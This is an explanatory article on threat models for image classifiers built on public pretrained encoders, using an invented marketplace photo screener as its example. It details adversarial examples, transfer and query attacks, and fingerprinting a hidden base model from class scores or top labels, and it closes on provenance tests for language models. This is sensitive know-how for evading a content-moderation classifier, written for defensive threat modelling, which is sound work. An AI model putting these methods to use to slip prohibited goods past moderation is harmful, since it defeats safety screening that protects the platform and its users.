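# Black-box threat models for classifiers built on public pretrained models

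## How a classifier is built from a public model, and what black-box means

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Training one from scratch requires a very large dataset and a lot of computing. The first training of a large general-purpose model usually takes weeks to months, according to *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). Teams therefore commonly start from a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large dataset and published for reuse. The pretrained model a team picks is its base model, and the classifier it deploys is the downstream classifier.

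The shortcut can make the difference between a working classifier and a useless one. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, adapted a public face-recognition model, VGG-Face, to recognise 65 people from only ten photographs of each, and reached 93.47% accuracy. When they trained the same architecture on the task from random weights, it did little better than guessing. (The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts.)

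Anyone can download the base model, including someone who wants the classifier to fail. Even if a company keeps its classifier's weights on a private server, an outsider may already have most of them. How many depends on how the company built the classifier.

### Encoder, features and head

The classifier has two parts. The encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features. The head turns the features into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. If f is the encoder, g the head and x the picture, the scores are g(f(x)).

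The encoder makes up most of the classifier. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues studied 18 public vision encoders in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), ranging from 21 million weights and 384 features to about 1.1 billion weights and 1,536 features. The features are general enough that different teams can attach different heads to the same encoder to classify pictures, outline objects or search an image collection.

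A head can be tiny compared with its encoder. In the simplest kind, a linear head, each class score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. With 768 features and ten classes, a linear head has 7,690 weights, while the encoder typically has 85 million. More elaborate heads can also be relatively small. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, a 2025 paper on reading X-rays, the head reduces 4,096 features to 512 numbers before scoring the labels. It has about 2.1 million trained weights, still only about 0.03% of the number in its seven-billion-weight encoder.

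The running example is an invented online marketplace for second-hand goods that screens the photographs sellers upload. Its photo screener sorts each picture into one of ten classes, nine for kinds of prohibited goods (such as knives, medicines and live animals) and one for ordinary goods. The marketplace's engineers built the screener on a downloaded vision encoder with 768 features. The screener returns only the top label, without scores. The marketplace has not published the encoder's name or how the engineers trained the rest of the screener.

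### Three ways to adapt the base model

Engineers usually start by copying the base model and replacing its last layer, which scored the old classes, with a new layer of random weights sized for the new ones. Chilamkurthy's tutorial for PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, describes the two main options for training the result. Engineers can train only the new layer and use the rest as a fixed feature extractor, or continue training the whole network. Wang and colleagues describe an option in between, which is to freeze the first K of the downstream classifier's N layers so that they stay exactly as they were in the base model.

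**Training only the head** means K = N − 1. This suits a new task that closely resembles the old one, and it needs little data or computing. Of the three methods, it gave Wang and colleagues their most accurate face recogniser (98.55%), as expected, since the base model already recognised faces. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) report in *Backbone is All You Need* that the design is also common in recent detectors of AI-generated images. They note that training the encoder as well can improve performance, but that a frozen encoder with a shallow head needs less hardware and works better with few training examples.

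A team can also **freeze the first K layers** and train the rest, with K somewhere between the extremes. The early layers already compute useful features of an image, so there is little reason to retrain them, while the later layers can adapt to the new task. This tends to work better than training only the head when the new task is less like the old one and the team has more data.

**Full fine-tuning** means K = 0, so training starts from the base model's weights and can change all of them. Wang and colleagues recommend it for tasks that differ a lot from the original task, provided there is enough data. Yang and colleagues observe that it is usual for small models and becomes less practical as models grow.

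A classifier can also be built with parameter-efficient adapters. The best-known method, *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. Nearly all the stored weights remain public, but the outputs change from the first adapted layer onward, so an attacker should not treat the result as a frozen encoder.

With the public copy, an attacker can reproduce the private computation through layer K. If the marketplace trained only the head, a seller with the same encoder can calculate the screener's features for any photograph exactly, provided he resizes and crops it as the screener does. If the engineers froze only the first K layers, he can calculate the output of layer K but has to guess at the rest. After full fine-tuning, no layer's output is guaranteed to match exactly. The two networks may still behave alike,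 but the degree of similarity has to be measured.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. The limit is called the perturbation budget and is usually written ε (epsilon). *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks, gives the standard definitions, stated here for a picture x with correct label c(x), a change δ and a classifier F. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, meaning F(x + δ) ≠ c(x). A targeted attack succeeds only if F(x + δ) equals a particular label that the attacker chose beforehand. In both cases, the size of δ may not exceed ε.

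Suppose a seller uploads a picture of a knife and the photo screener labels it medicine. This counts as a successful untargeted attack, but the marketplace still blocks the listing. The seller needs the screener to label the knife as ordinary goods, which is a targeted attack and generally harder.

Researchers mostly measure the size of a change in one of two ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker alters three colour values by 3, −4 and 0, the L-infinity norm is 4 and the L2 norm is 5.

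Musso et al. and Pulfer et al. both use an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each may change by at most eight steps, but all of them may change at once. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If every value changes by the full eight steps, the L2 norm of the change is about 12 when values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. A reader therefore learns very little from an epsilon quoted without its norm.

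Neither norm measures what a person would notice. Wang and colleagues criticized the whole family of such norms for this and instead used DSSIM, which compares the structure of two images and is 0 when they are identical. Researchers still usually use the norms because they are easy to compute and to compare across papers.

### Attacking a model that one cannot see

An attacker who has the full classifier can calculate how a small change in each pixel affects the scores, then change the pixels in the most damaging direction. An attacker without it has two main options.

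In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the picture on a surrogate, a model he has full access to, and then sends it to the target without having used any feedback from the target. Suya and colleagues tie the success of such attacks to how similar the surrogate is to the target, especially in its decision boundaries, and to how well the attack finds changes that are not specific to the surrogate. Keeping the target's weights secret is not enough to prevent these attacks, because the attacker doesn't need them.

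In a query-based attack, the attacker sends a picture to the target, looks at the output, adjusts the picture and sends it again. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) separates score-based attacks, which use the target's confidence scores, from decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. The photo screener returns only the top label, so only decision-based attacks apply. Suya and colleagues call this setting hard-label. They also describe hybrid attacks, which combine the two routes by starting from a surrogate and refining the result with queries.

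Some attackers cannot query the target classifier at all. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone who writes malware to get past a victim's detector but cannot test it there. A marketplace seller can learn whether each upload is accepted, although he may lose his account after repeated rejections.

### Why neither label fits

An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the target, which in NIST's definition includes the training data, the architecture and the training settings. NIST gives testing against the worst case as the main reason for studying such a strong attacker. An attacker with black-box access knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send inputs and read the outputs.

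Suppose the engineers trained only a linear head for the screener. The seller does not have white-box access, because he lacks the head, the training photographs and perhaps even the list of classes. But if he has the right encoder, he has all but 7,690 of the classifier's roughly 85 million weights.

Those few weights determine which features go with which label. But the head receives only the features, and Wang and colleagues base their attack on this limitation. If an altered picture of a knife produces exactly the same features as a picture of a teapot, the screener must give both the same label, whatever the head's weights are. The same argument applies at layer K when only the first K layers are frozen. An attacker can do all the work of matching features on his own computer, but in practice a small perturbation budget lets him get them close rather than identical. Whether that is close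 enough has to be tested by experiment.

When a classifier uses a frozen public encoder, an attacker can download the encoder and gain most of the powers that white-box testing assumes. This weakens a common objection to such testing. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) calls the white-box threat model unrealistic because it gives attackers powers that are hard to obtain in practice. That objection is fair for a model trained privately from scratch.

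Researchers have not settled on a name for this position. Many call it gray-box, but the term's meaning varies. NIST applies it to anything between white-box and black-box, including an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, and one who knows the weights but not the training data. Musso and colleagues use it more narrowly, for an attacker who has the detector's public encoder, including its weights, but does not know the type or depth of the head. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses it for systems that combine reusable open-source parts with proprietary ones. Wang and colleagues avoid the term and speak of white-box access to the base model with black-box access to the model built on it. Suya and colleagues count attackers with varying knowledge of the architecture and training data as black-box, as long as they have no direct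 access to the target's parameters.

The same seller could therefore be called a gray-box attacker in one paper and a black-box attacker in another. If a threat model is described only as "black-box", readers can't tell whether the attacker has the encoder, which is the fact that matters most here.

An attacker may have the public encoder and know nothing else about the classifier. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker and the user have downloaded the same encoder, but that the attacker has no access to the task the user built on it. An attack prepared under that assumption is called downstream-agnostic, and it works only on the encoder's features.

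### Three relations between the public model and the deployed one

"The attacker has a public model" can describe three quite different situations.

The team may have deployed the public model unchanged. The marketplace could have done this if it had found a published classifier that already sorted photographs into its ten classes. A seller who downloaded the same file would then have the target model itself and could use it to prepare a white-box attack. Only details outside the model would remain secret, such as how the marketplace resizes pictures or which labels lead to a block.

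The public model may instead be the ancestor of the deployed one, as in the screener. The attacker has the base model, but the team has added a head and may have retrained some or all of the layers. Everything above about K applies here. The public model often cannot do the deployed task, because a bare encoder has no classes and a base model with a thousand classes of everyday objects may have none for prohibited goods. Attacks on the ancestor therefore often target features instead of labels.

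The public model may also be unrelated to the target, sharing its task but none of its weights. In the threat model of Sitawarin and colleagues, transfer attack with public models (TAPM), the attacker uses public models for the target's task as surrogates. The attacker has full access to all such models and can submit adversarial inputs to the target. He cannot train or fine-tune a network or run a query-based attack. TAPM excludes the target from the set of public models, so it does not cover a public model deployed unchanged. It also does not cover a bare encoder that the target was built from, because the encoder performs no task by itself. A team that tests only against TAPM may therefore never test attacks using the one public model that shares weights with its own.

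Suya and colleagues' taxonomy has a similar gap. It sorts public surrogates by how much their training data overlaps with the target's, but not by whether the target was built from them. Two encoders trained on the same pictures would fall into the same category, even if the target was built on only one of them.

The seller who wants to fool the screener can try any public model that labels photographs of goods. He can also try fingerprinting, which means working out from the screener's answers which encoder it is built on.

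## Checking whether the assumption holds

A threat model in which the seller builds on a public model assumes that teams start from public models because these perform well enough, and that an attacker can obtain the same model or another about as good. Either assumption can be false for a particular system, so each needs its own check.

The marketplace's engineers can check the claim about reuse by reading their own training code, which names the base model. Broader statistics are more useful to people who can't see that code, such as an outside auditor or a seller deciding which encoders to try first.

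### What a public model saves

Teams reuse models because doing so takes far less data and computing than training from scratch. Wang and colleagues trained a face recogniser on only 650 photographs, ten per person, because the base model's developers had already trained it on 2.6 million, or 4,000 times as many. Google's InceptionV3, another popular base model, took two weeks to train on eight graphics processors, with about 1.28 million labelled images.

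Ten photographs per class is an extreme case, though, and recognising new faces is very close to what the base model already did. The experiment doesn't show that a team with plenty of data needs a public model. If the marketplace has millions of photographs that its moderators have labelled, it might do just as well training from scratch.

An attacker needs just as little training data. If ten photographs per class are enough for the screener's task, the seller can train his own ten-class head with a hundred.

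### What the model hubs show

Hugging Face is the largest model hub, a website where developers publish models for others to download. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied its download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine authors worked for Hugging Face, which gave the team access to internal records. The team counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, leaving 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models. These accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

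The 200 most-downloaded models of each week came to 2,875 different models. They were about a third of one percent of the 851,000 models but accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. An attacker who has to guess a base model can therefore start with a fairly short list, and an even shorter one if he knows that the target classifies images.

Paid annotators traced which of the same 2,875 models were built from another model's weights. Models made by supervised fine-tuning accounted for 21% of downloads, models made by further pretraining for 16%, and quantized copies, which store the weights at lower precision, for 4%. Reuse is therefore routine among the most downloaded models.

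The chains can be long. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the metadata of 1.86 million Hugging Face models to build family trees. One language model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations, and some lineages were nearly 40 generations deep. The screener's base model could itself be a fine-tuned copy of a better-known encoder. A seller who downloaded the better-known encoder would then have a model closely related to the base model, but with different weights.

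The most-downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data detects explicit images, and they suggest that people may use it for content moderation, which is close to the photo screener's job. The ranking is less certain because it comes from the hub's public download counter. The model is missing from Longpre and colleagues' top ten, which excludes repeated downloads and any made more than a year after a model's creation. Still, a seller looking for a ready-made moderation classifier would find at least one.

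Records of ancestry are patchy. Laufer and colleagues could count only the relationships that developers had logged. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical metadata field missing or wrong. The records are probably better for popular models. According to a study cited in *Learning From the Best* (2026), the 1,000 most-downloaded models had better documentation than the 1,000 least-downloaded.

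The bigger problem is that hubs only list published models. The marketplace will never upload its screener, so no family tree will include it. A download also doesn't mean that anyone deployed the model. Longpre and colleagues call downloads a proxy for use and give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, which automatically downloads one small model as part of its software tests.

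### What mobile apps contain

Researchers can examine deployed models by taking apart mobile apps, many of which contain their models. For *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) downloaded 62,822 Android apps from image-related categories of Google Play. They found 267 working TensorFlow Lite models in 101 apps and compared them with the public models on TensorFlow Hub, Google's model collection.

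Huang and colleagues used two measures. Structural similarity is twice the number of layers that two models share in the same order, divided by the total number of layers in both. Two 30-layer models that share 27 layers score 2 × 27 / 60 = 0.9. Models with a high score can still have different weights, because a team can copy a design and train it from scratch. The researchers therefore also compared the weights of models that scored at least 0.8. This second measure, parametric similarity, is the longest unbroken run of layers with identical weights, as a share of all the layers compared. For a classifier with K frozen layers out of N, it is roughly K/N.

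Of the 267 models, 182 were identical copies from Google's ready-made Mobile Vision component, which their developers had apparently not adapted. Of the other 85, 52 were more than 80% similar in structure to a public model, and 43, or about half, shared more than 43.93% of their parameters with one.

The true share of models derived from public ones may be higher, because the parametric measure counts only layers whose weights match exactly. A fully fine-tuned model can score close to zero even if it started from a public one.

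The sample is old, however, and covers only small models that run on phones, and only those that the researchers could unpack from an app and run. Companies that encrypt their models or keep them on a server, as the marketplace does, could use public pretrained models more or less often. *Smart App Attack* (2022) and *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) both describe pretrained models as the usual choice in mobile apps, but they cite earlier studies for this, so they add little evidence to the 2021 count.

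### Whether an attacker can get the same model

If the base model is on a hub, it is usually trivial to download. Some developers gate their models, so that users must accept conditions or share details first, but a username and an email address are often enough. Gated models made up only about 3.6% of downloads in the 2025 part of Longpre and colleagues' sample.

Size is rarely an obstacle either. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, and Yang and colleagues list models of around that size among those a person can fine-tune on a consumer graphics card. The average was much higher, at about 20 billion, because of a few very large models.

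An attacker may still be able to get a base model that isn't on a public hub. Wang and colleagues point out that if a company offers its proprietary base model to customers, an attacker can pose as a customer to obtain it. The assumption is safest to drop when nobody outside the company has ever had the weights.

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reports on a survey of 271 AI practitioners. Their systems often restricted access to the model and its training data, and the black-box attacks in the research literature assumed impractical numbers of queries. A public base model is valuable to an attacker in these conditions because he can prepare an attack on it without the private data and with few or no queries.

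### A test for "about as good"

An attacker who doesn't have the base model needs a substitute, and someone has to decide how good it must be. Suya and colleagues suggest a threshold for a related question, whether an attacker has enough data to train a useful surrogate. They count the data as enough if the surrogate's accuracy is no more than X% below the target's, but they leave X open. The same comparison works for public models, with the gap measured in percentage points.

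For the photo screener, the engineers could run the test in four steps.

1. **Collect new test photographs**, with equal numbers from each of the ten classes. Old listings are risky, because a public model's developers may have trained on them. This is often impossible to check, since only about 39% of downloads in 2025 were of models whose training data was both disclosed and available. Equal numbers matter because most uploads are ordinary goods. If 95% are, a model that labels everything as ordinary scores 95%.
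2. **Search the hubs** for ready-made classifiers of prohibited goods and for general encoders. Download counts and links to fine-tuned descendants are useful for finding candidates.
3. **Adapt the best candidates** with only the photographs and computing power that a seller could plausibly get, and record how much of each they took.
4. **Measure the gap** between the screener's accuracy and each candidate's on the same photographs.

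Suppose the screener gets 94% of 2,000 new photographs right, and the engineers find the following. All the numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Photographs the seller must label | Accuracy | Gap in points | X = 2 | X = 5 | X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made public classifier | 0 | 76% | 18 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Public encoder with a new head | 100 | 86% | 8 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
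| Same encoder with a new head | 2,000 | 90% | 4 | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The engineers' conclusion about the same screener depends on X. With X = 2, they would conclude that no public model is about as good as theirs. With X = 5, they would have to worry about a seller willing to label 2,000 photographs. With X = 10, they would have to worry even about a seller with a hundred photographs and a free afternoon.

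X has no single correct value, so the engineers should choose it before they see any results. They should also report the gap itself and the number of photographs used to measure it, so that readers can apply a different X.

The test set has to be large enough for the chosen X. With 2,000 photographs, the 95% margin of error on the four-point gap is about 1.7 points, assuming the two accuracy scores are independent. With 200 photographs, it is more than five points, so the engineers couldn't tell whether the candidate passes at X = 5.

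Accuracy also doesn't show whether two models make the same mistakes. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks that copy a model through its answers, distinguishes accuracy from fidelity, the share of inputs on which two models return the same label. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate could agree on every photograph, or on only 80% if they fail on different ones. Transfer attacks depend on how similar the two models are, so fidelity is worth measuring too. The engineers can measure it easily because they have the screener, whereas the seller would have to use queries to do so.

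A candidate that fails the test may still be useful to an attacker. Suya and colleagues note that a surrogate trained on quite different data can still capture some of the content of images, which attackers can exploit. A gap wider than X therefore suggests a weaker surrogate, but only running the attack can show whether the screener resists it.

The threshold also shouldn't rule out the screener's own base model. If the engineers froze the encoder, a seller with the same encoder has the screener's exact features, even if his classification head is poor and the accuracy gap is large. If the base model is public, it belongs in the threat model whatever the gap.

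### Where the assumption is weak

Suya and colleagues warn that good pretrained models come mainly from work on images, and that attackers may not find them in other domains, especially security-critical ones. Oliynyk and colleagues similarly say that availability varies with the type of data. Neither group measured availability. Oliynyk and colleagues also found that papers on copying image classifiers often leave out whether the attacker's own model was pretrained, so it is hard to tell from them how much starting from a public model helps.

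I would separate the stakes of a task from the type of data it uses.

Many security-critical tasks use ordinary images, and it is easy to find a public pretrained model for them. Wang and colleagues built an iris recogniser for 1,000 people on VGG16, a public model trained on photographs of everyday objects. Theirs was a research model, but Musso and colleagues report that recent detectors of AI-generated images also commonly use frozen public encoders. For image tasks like these, the warning seems to overstate the strength of the defender's position.

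It is more convincing for malware. A malware classifier often works on a table of measurements taken from a program file, such as its size and the system functions it calls, and an image encoder isn't useful for such data. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, models for text, images, audio, and text combined with images account for 97% of downloads, while tabular models account for about 0.1%. A malware team is therefore less likely to have started from a popular public model. But a good public malware classifier could exist without being popular, and an attacker needs only one, so the team should still search for one before dropping the assumption.

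Unusual sensors fall in between. Most image encoders expect three colour channels. A greyscale X-ray fits if engineers copy it into all three, and the chest X-ray classifier described earlier does use a general-purpose public encoder. A satellite image with twelve bands of light doesn't fit, so the engineers would have to replace at least the first layer. Every later layer would then receive different inputs, so an attacker with the public encoder couldn't calculate the exact features, even if he knew nearly all the weights.

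Proprietary data can undermine both claims at once. A company with a very large private collection may train its own encoder, which leaves the attacker with only unrelated models. If nobody outside the company has similar data, the models the attacker adapts may also perform much worse than the company's. The company learns most from a wide gap on the adequacy test in this situation.

A team that finds no adequate public model should repeat the search at least once a year. Longpre and colleagues observe that better or more efficient versions of a model typically appear well within that time.

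## What the attacker can learn about the base model

A public encoder helps the seller most if he knows that the marketplace used it. He may have only a rough idea of which encoders are likely, or he may have the entire screener on his laptop. It helps to separate four levels of knowledge, from least to most:

1. **A pool of candidates.** The seller has a list of public models that probably includes the base model.
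2. **The exact base model.** He knows which model it is, including the version, since two releases under one name can have different weights.
3. **The frozen layers.** He also knows K, the number of layers the engineers left unchanged.
4. **The full deployed weights.** He has the whole classifier, including the head.

Even the lowest level can be dangerous, because with a pool of seven encoders, the seller can prepare a version of his knife picture for each one and upload them all. If he knows the right encoder, he needs only one upload, and if he knows K, he knows which layer to attack.

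### A public model deployed unchanged

If the marketplace had deployed a public classifier unchanged, a seller who identified it would go straight to the fourth level, with white-box access to the target.

*FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) shows that an attacker can identify many public classifiers in fewer than three queries each. The paper covers 35 classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The attacker first runs every model he knows on his own photographs and records the labels. He then sends the target the photograph that should rule out the most candidates, eliminates those that gave it a different label than the target did, and repeats.

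An attacker can identify the base model from the labels it gives to ordinary photographs because even good ImageNet classifiers mislabel 15% to 30% of them, and they make different mistakes. If each photograph split the candidate models evenly among four labels, the attacker could tell 64 models apart with three photographs. The photographs are unaltered, so the target's owner has nothing unusual to detect.

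The team may have compressed or lightly retrained the model before deploying it. An attacker may still be able to identify the original model using Maho and colleagues' method, which measures how closely the target's answers follow each candidate's. The attacker then has a model closely related to the target, but not the target's exact weights.

The method needs public models that use the same labels as the target. The photo screener has ten classes of its own, so the seller needs a method that still works after the engineers replace the model's classification head.

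### What the attacker can find by reading

The seller can start without sending the screener anything. A company blog post, a conference talk or the technical documentation may name the base model.

Tutorials help an attacker because engineers often keep the default settings. Wang and colleagues followed the official tutorials for three machine-learning platforms. Google's tutorial used InceptionV3 and trained only the head, and its sample code had no setting for anything else. PyTorch's tutorial used ResNet18 and indicated that head-only training was more accurate than full fine-tuning. Microsoft's tutorial recommended ResNet18 with full fine-tuning. A seller who knew only which platform the marketplace used could have guessed both the base model and K. Google also advertised customers who had deployed models with its service, which gave attackers a list of possible targets. These defaults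 date from 2018 or earlier, and engineers can change any default, so an attacker still needs to check such a guess.

An app's list of open-source components may name the encoder, because many open licences require anyone who redistributes a work to include its copyright notice. A company that keeps its classifier on a server doesn't distribute the model and may not have to publish a notice. Job adverts that list experience with a particular encoder can also help narrow down the possible base models, but they are weaker evidence because the job may involve a different product.

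Files shipped to devices are the best source. If the marketplace put the screener in its phone app to check pictures before upload, the seller might be able to extract the whole model, as Huang and colleagues did with models from other apps. If the app contained only the encoder and the head stayed on the server, he would still get the deployed encoder, including any fine-tuning, which would be more useful to him than the public copy.

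### Fingerprinting from class scores

If reading doesn't settle the question, the attacker can test each candidate against the target. Wang and colleagues designed a fingerprinting method for classifiers in which only a linear head was trained. The scores of such a classifier are

S(x) = W f(x) + b

where f(x) is the encoder's features, W is the head's weights and b is its bias, a constant for each class. The method has four steps.

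1. For each candidate encoder, the attacker adjusts the pixels of a picture until the candidate's features are as close to zero as possible. He can do this on his own computer.
2. He sends the picture to the target. If the target uses that encoder, f(x) is close to zero, so W f(x) nearly vanishes whatever the weights are, and only b remains.
3. The biases of the different classes are usually close together, so the target gives every class nearly the same probability. With the wrong encoder, the features aren't zero and the probabilities are usually very uneven.
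4. He measures the unevenness for each candidate and picks the lowest, provided it is below a threshold.

The measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth. For n probabilities that add up to 1, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / 2n

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all classes have the same probability and approaches 1 when one class out of many has nearly all of it. Suppose the screener returned probabilities. If it gave an ordinary photograph of a knife 91% for knives and 1% for each of the other nine classes, the coefficient would be 0.81. If it gave a fingerprint picture 11% for five classes and 9% for the other five, the coefficient would be 0.05.

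Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven downstream classifiers, each built on a different public model. They sent ten fingerprint pictures per candidate and averaged the results. The coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right candidate and at least 0.443 for the wrong ones, so they suggested a threshold of 0.1. The method also distinguished two releases of InceptionV3, with values below 0.075 for the right release and above 0.751 for the wrong one.

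The threshold also worked for three more classifiers built by following the tutorials, although the one built with Google's tutorial came fairly close to it, at 0.061. Ten or so classifiers is a small sample, and the photo screener could well be an exception. If the engineers trained its head on typical uploads, which are mostly ordinary goods, the bias for that class might be much higher than for the other classes. The probabilities would then be uneven even with the right encoder.

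The method fails when the engineers have trained more than the head. The attacker's picture produces zero features in the public encoder, but the retrained layers compute different features from it, so W f(x) is no longer zero. Wang and colleagues tried the fingerprint pictures on a traffic-sign classifier with only its first ten layers frozen and on a fully fine-tuned flower classifier. The coefficient was always above 0.839. An attacker who sees only high values can't tell whether the base model is missing from his pool or the engineers trained more layers. Either way, he can expect his attack to work less well, so he may look for an easier target.

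The seller has a more basic problem, which is that the screener doesn't return scores at all.

### Fingerprinting from the top label

*Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that needs only the classifier's top label. For each candidate encoder, the attacker takes an ordinary photograph, such as one of a knife, and adjusts a plain grey picture until the encoder gives both pictures nearly the same features. The adjusted picture usually looks like abstract noise to a person.

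The attacker sends both pictures to the target. If the target uses that encoder, its head receives nearly the same features twice and will probably label both pictures as knives. If it uses a different encoder, the noise will probably get some other label. The attacker repeats this with many pairs and picks the candidate with the highest share of matching labels. If that share is below a threshold, he concludes that none of the candidates is the base model. For c classes, the threshold is 1.5/c or 30%, whichever is larger, so it would be 30% for the screener.

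Chen and colleagues built 126 classifiers with frozen encoders, one for each combination of seven base models, six tasks and three head designs. The number of correct identifications depended on how many pairs they sent and on whether the pairs started from real photographs or random noise.

| Pairs per candidate | Total queries for seven candidates | Correct, starting from photographs | Correct, starting from random noise |
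|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 70 | 84% | 42% |
| 10 | 140 | 95% | 51% |
| 50 | 700 | 100% | 63% |
| 100 | 1,400 | 100% | 65% |

These figures apply only when the right base model is in the pool. Chen and colleagues also tested 18 classifiers built on a model outside the pool and 36 trained from scratch. The method should have returned no answer for all 54, but it named a base model for ten of them, or 19%.

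Such errors can happen because a classifier may give many unfamiliar pictures the same label. For example, a handwritten-digit classifier built on VGG19 gave matching labels to 86% of the pairs made for a different model, AlexNet. Chen and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, in which the attacker ignores all matches on the most common label and accepts the answer only if at least seven matches remain. Seven is log₂(1/α) rounded up, where α = 0.01 is the accepted risk of being fooled by a classifier that assigns labels at random.

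With ten pairs per candidate, 32 of the 126 classifiers passed the stricter test, and with 50 pairs, 125 did. Every accepted answer was correct, but the right base model was in the pool for all 126, and ruling out a random classifier doesn't rule out one built on some other encoder. This accuracy is therefore not evidence that the test fixes the 19% problem.

With the stricter test, the seller could lose his account before he got his answer. The screener probably labels most noise as ordinary goods, and the seller would have to set aside matches with that label. Each of the seven remaining matches would consist of two pictures labelled as prohibited, so he would have at least 14 uploads blocked.

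Unlike Wang and colleagues' method, this one can work when the attacker doesn't know K. The attacker makes pairs for each possible depth, tests them from shallowest to deepest until no candidate passes the threshold, and takes the last depth that passed as the estimate. Chen and colleagues tried this on classifiers built on shortened encoders, with all the remaining layers frozen. The method was right for all 126 classifiers when they had removed the last block of layers, but for only 83 when they had removed the last two. Early layers compute generic features such as edges and textures, so a picture that matches a photograph at those layers looks much like it, and almost any classifier will give both the same label.

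Fine-tuning also makes identification harder, but not impossible. Accuracy generally fell as Chen and colleagues retrained more blocks. It fell most for encoders with batch normalization, which rescales values using running averages, probably because those averages shift during training.

### Candidates available only as a service

Some companies let customers send pictures to an encoder and receive features but don't release its weights. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can still use such an encoder as a candidate. The method also looks for pictures with matching features, but it estimates how to adjust each pixel by sending the encoder many slightly different pictures. This takes about a million queries per candidate, at an estimated cost of around $100. With six candidates, the target receives only 310 queries, made up of ten ordinary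 photographs and 50 synthetic pictures for each candidate.

Fu and colleagues tested their attack on 18 image classifiers with frozen encoders. They identified the encoder in 16 and got no answer for the other two. They then repeated the test on six of the classifiers with the right encoder removed from the pool of candidate encoders, and got a wrong encoder for one. They nevertheless claim in the paper's introduction that the attack never makes false-positive predictions.

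Their scoring rule can also identify an encoder from a single match. It selects a candidate if that candidate's share of matches is more than 1.7 standard deviations above the average of all candidates, and no other candidate's is. For one food classifier, the right encoder had one match out of 50 and the others had none, which the rule counted as a clear identification. The rule can also never select a candidate from a pool of four or fewer, because the highest share among n candidates can be at most (n − 1)/√n standard deviations above the average, which is 1.5 for four.

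An attacker who identifies an encoder in this way knows its name but doesn't have its weights. He has less than an attacker at the second level normally has, and a threat model should record the difference.

### Provenance tests for language models

Recent research on tracing a model's origin is mostly about language models, and much of it aims to help developers enforce their licences. If a marketplace used a language model to screen the text of its listings, a seller could use the tests from this research to identify the model. The tests need the model to produce text, so they wouldn't work on a classifier that returns only scores or labels from a new head.

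*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that identifies a model's parent using only text output. The test sends the same prompts to the suspect model, its possible parents and a set of unrelated control models, then compares the first token (a word or part of a word) of each answer. It reports a possible parent as the real one if its first tokens match the suspect's significantly more often than any other model's do. In trials on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the reported parents were correct, and the test found 80–90% of the true relationships. Choosing prompts on which known models disagree reduced the number of prompts needed to 500, with similar accuracy.

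The choice of control models matters a lot. With only four controls picked at random, the share of correct reports fell to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on another, which included more specialised models. If a coding model is compared only with general-purpose ones, ordinary similarities between coding models can look like shared ancestry.

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) ask multiple-choice questions instead. They choose 40 questions on which the base model confidently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. Correct answers are less useful because any good model may give them. They ask each question once for each rotation of its options, which takes 160 queries if the questions have four options. The tester needs the base model's score for each option but only text from the suspect model.

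Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their method detected 87.8% of the related pairs. On the same pairs, Nikolić and colleagues' test detected 19.4%. The method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), which needs full access to the base model but can work with only text from the suspect model, detected 7.1%.

Much of this gap comes from prompt format. Zhang and colleagues sent plain text to the original models but used chat formatting for many of the suspect models, and the older tests did little better than guessing under those conditions. When they used plain text throughout, the best older test detected 81.6% of related pairs and their own test detected 89.8%. An attacker often can't control the formatting that a service adds, so the comparison with mismatched formats is probably more realistic.

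Even a 1% false-alarm rate adds up if the attacker has a long list of candidates. If he tests 50 unrelated models and the errors are independent, he has about a 40% chance of at least one false match.

### Reconstructing a family tree

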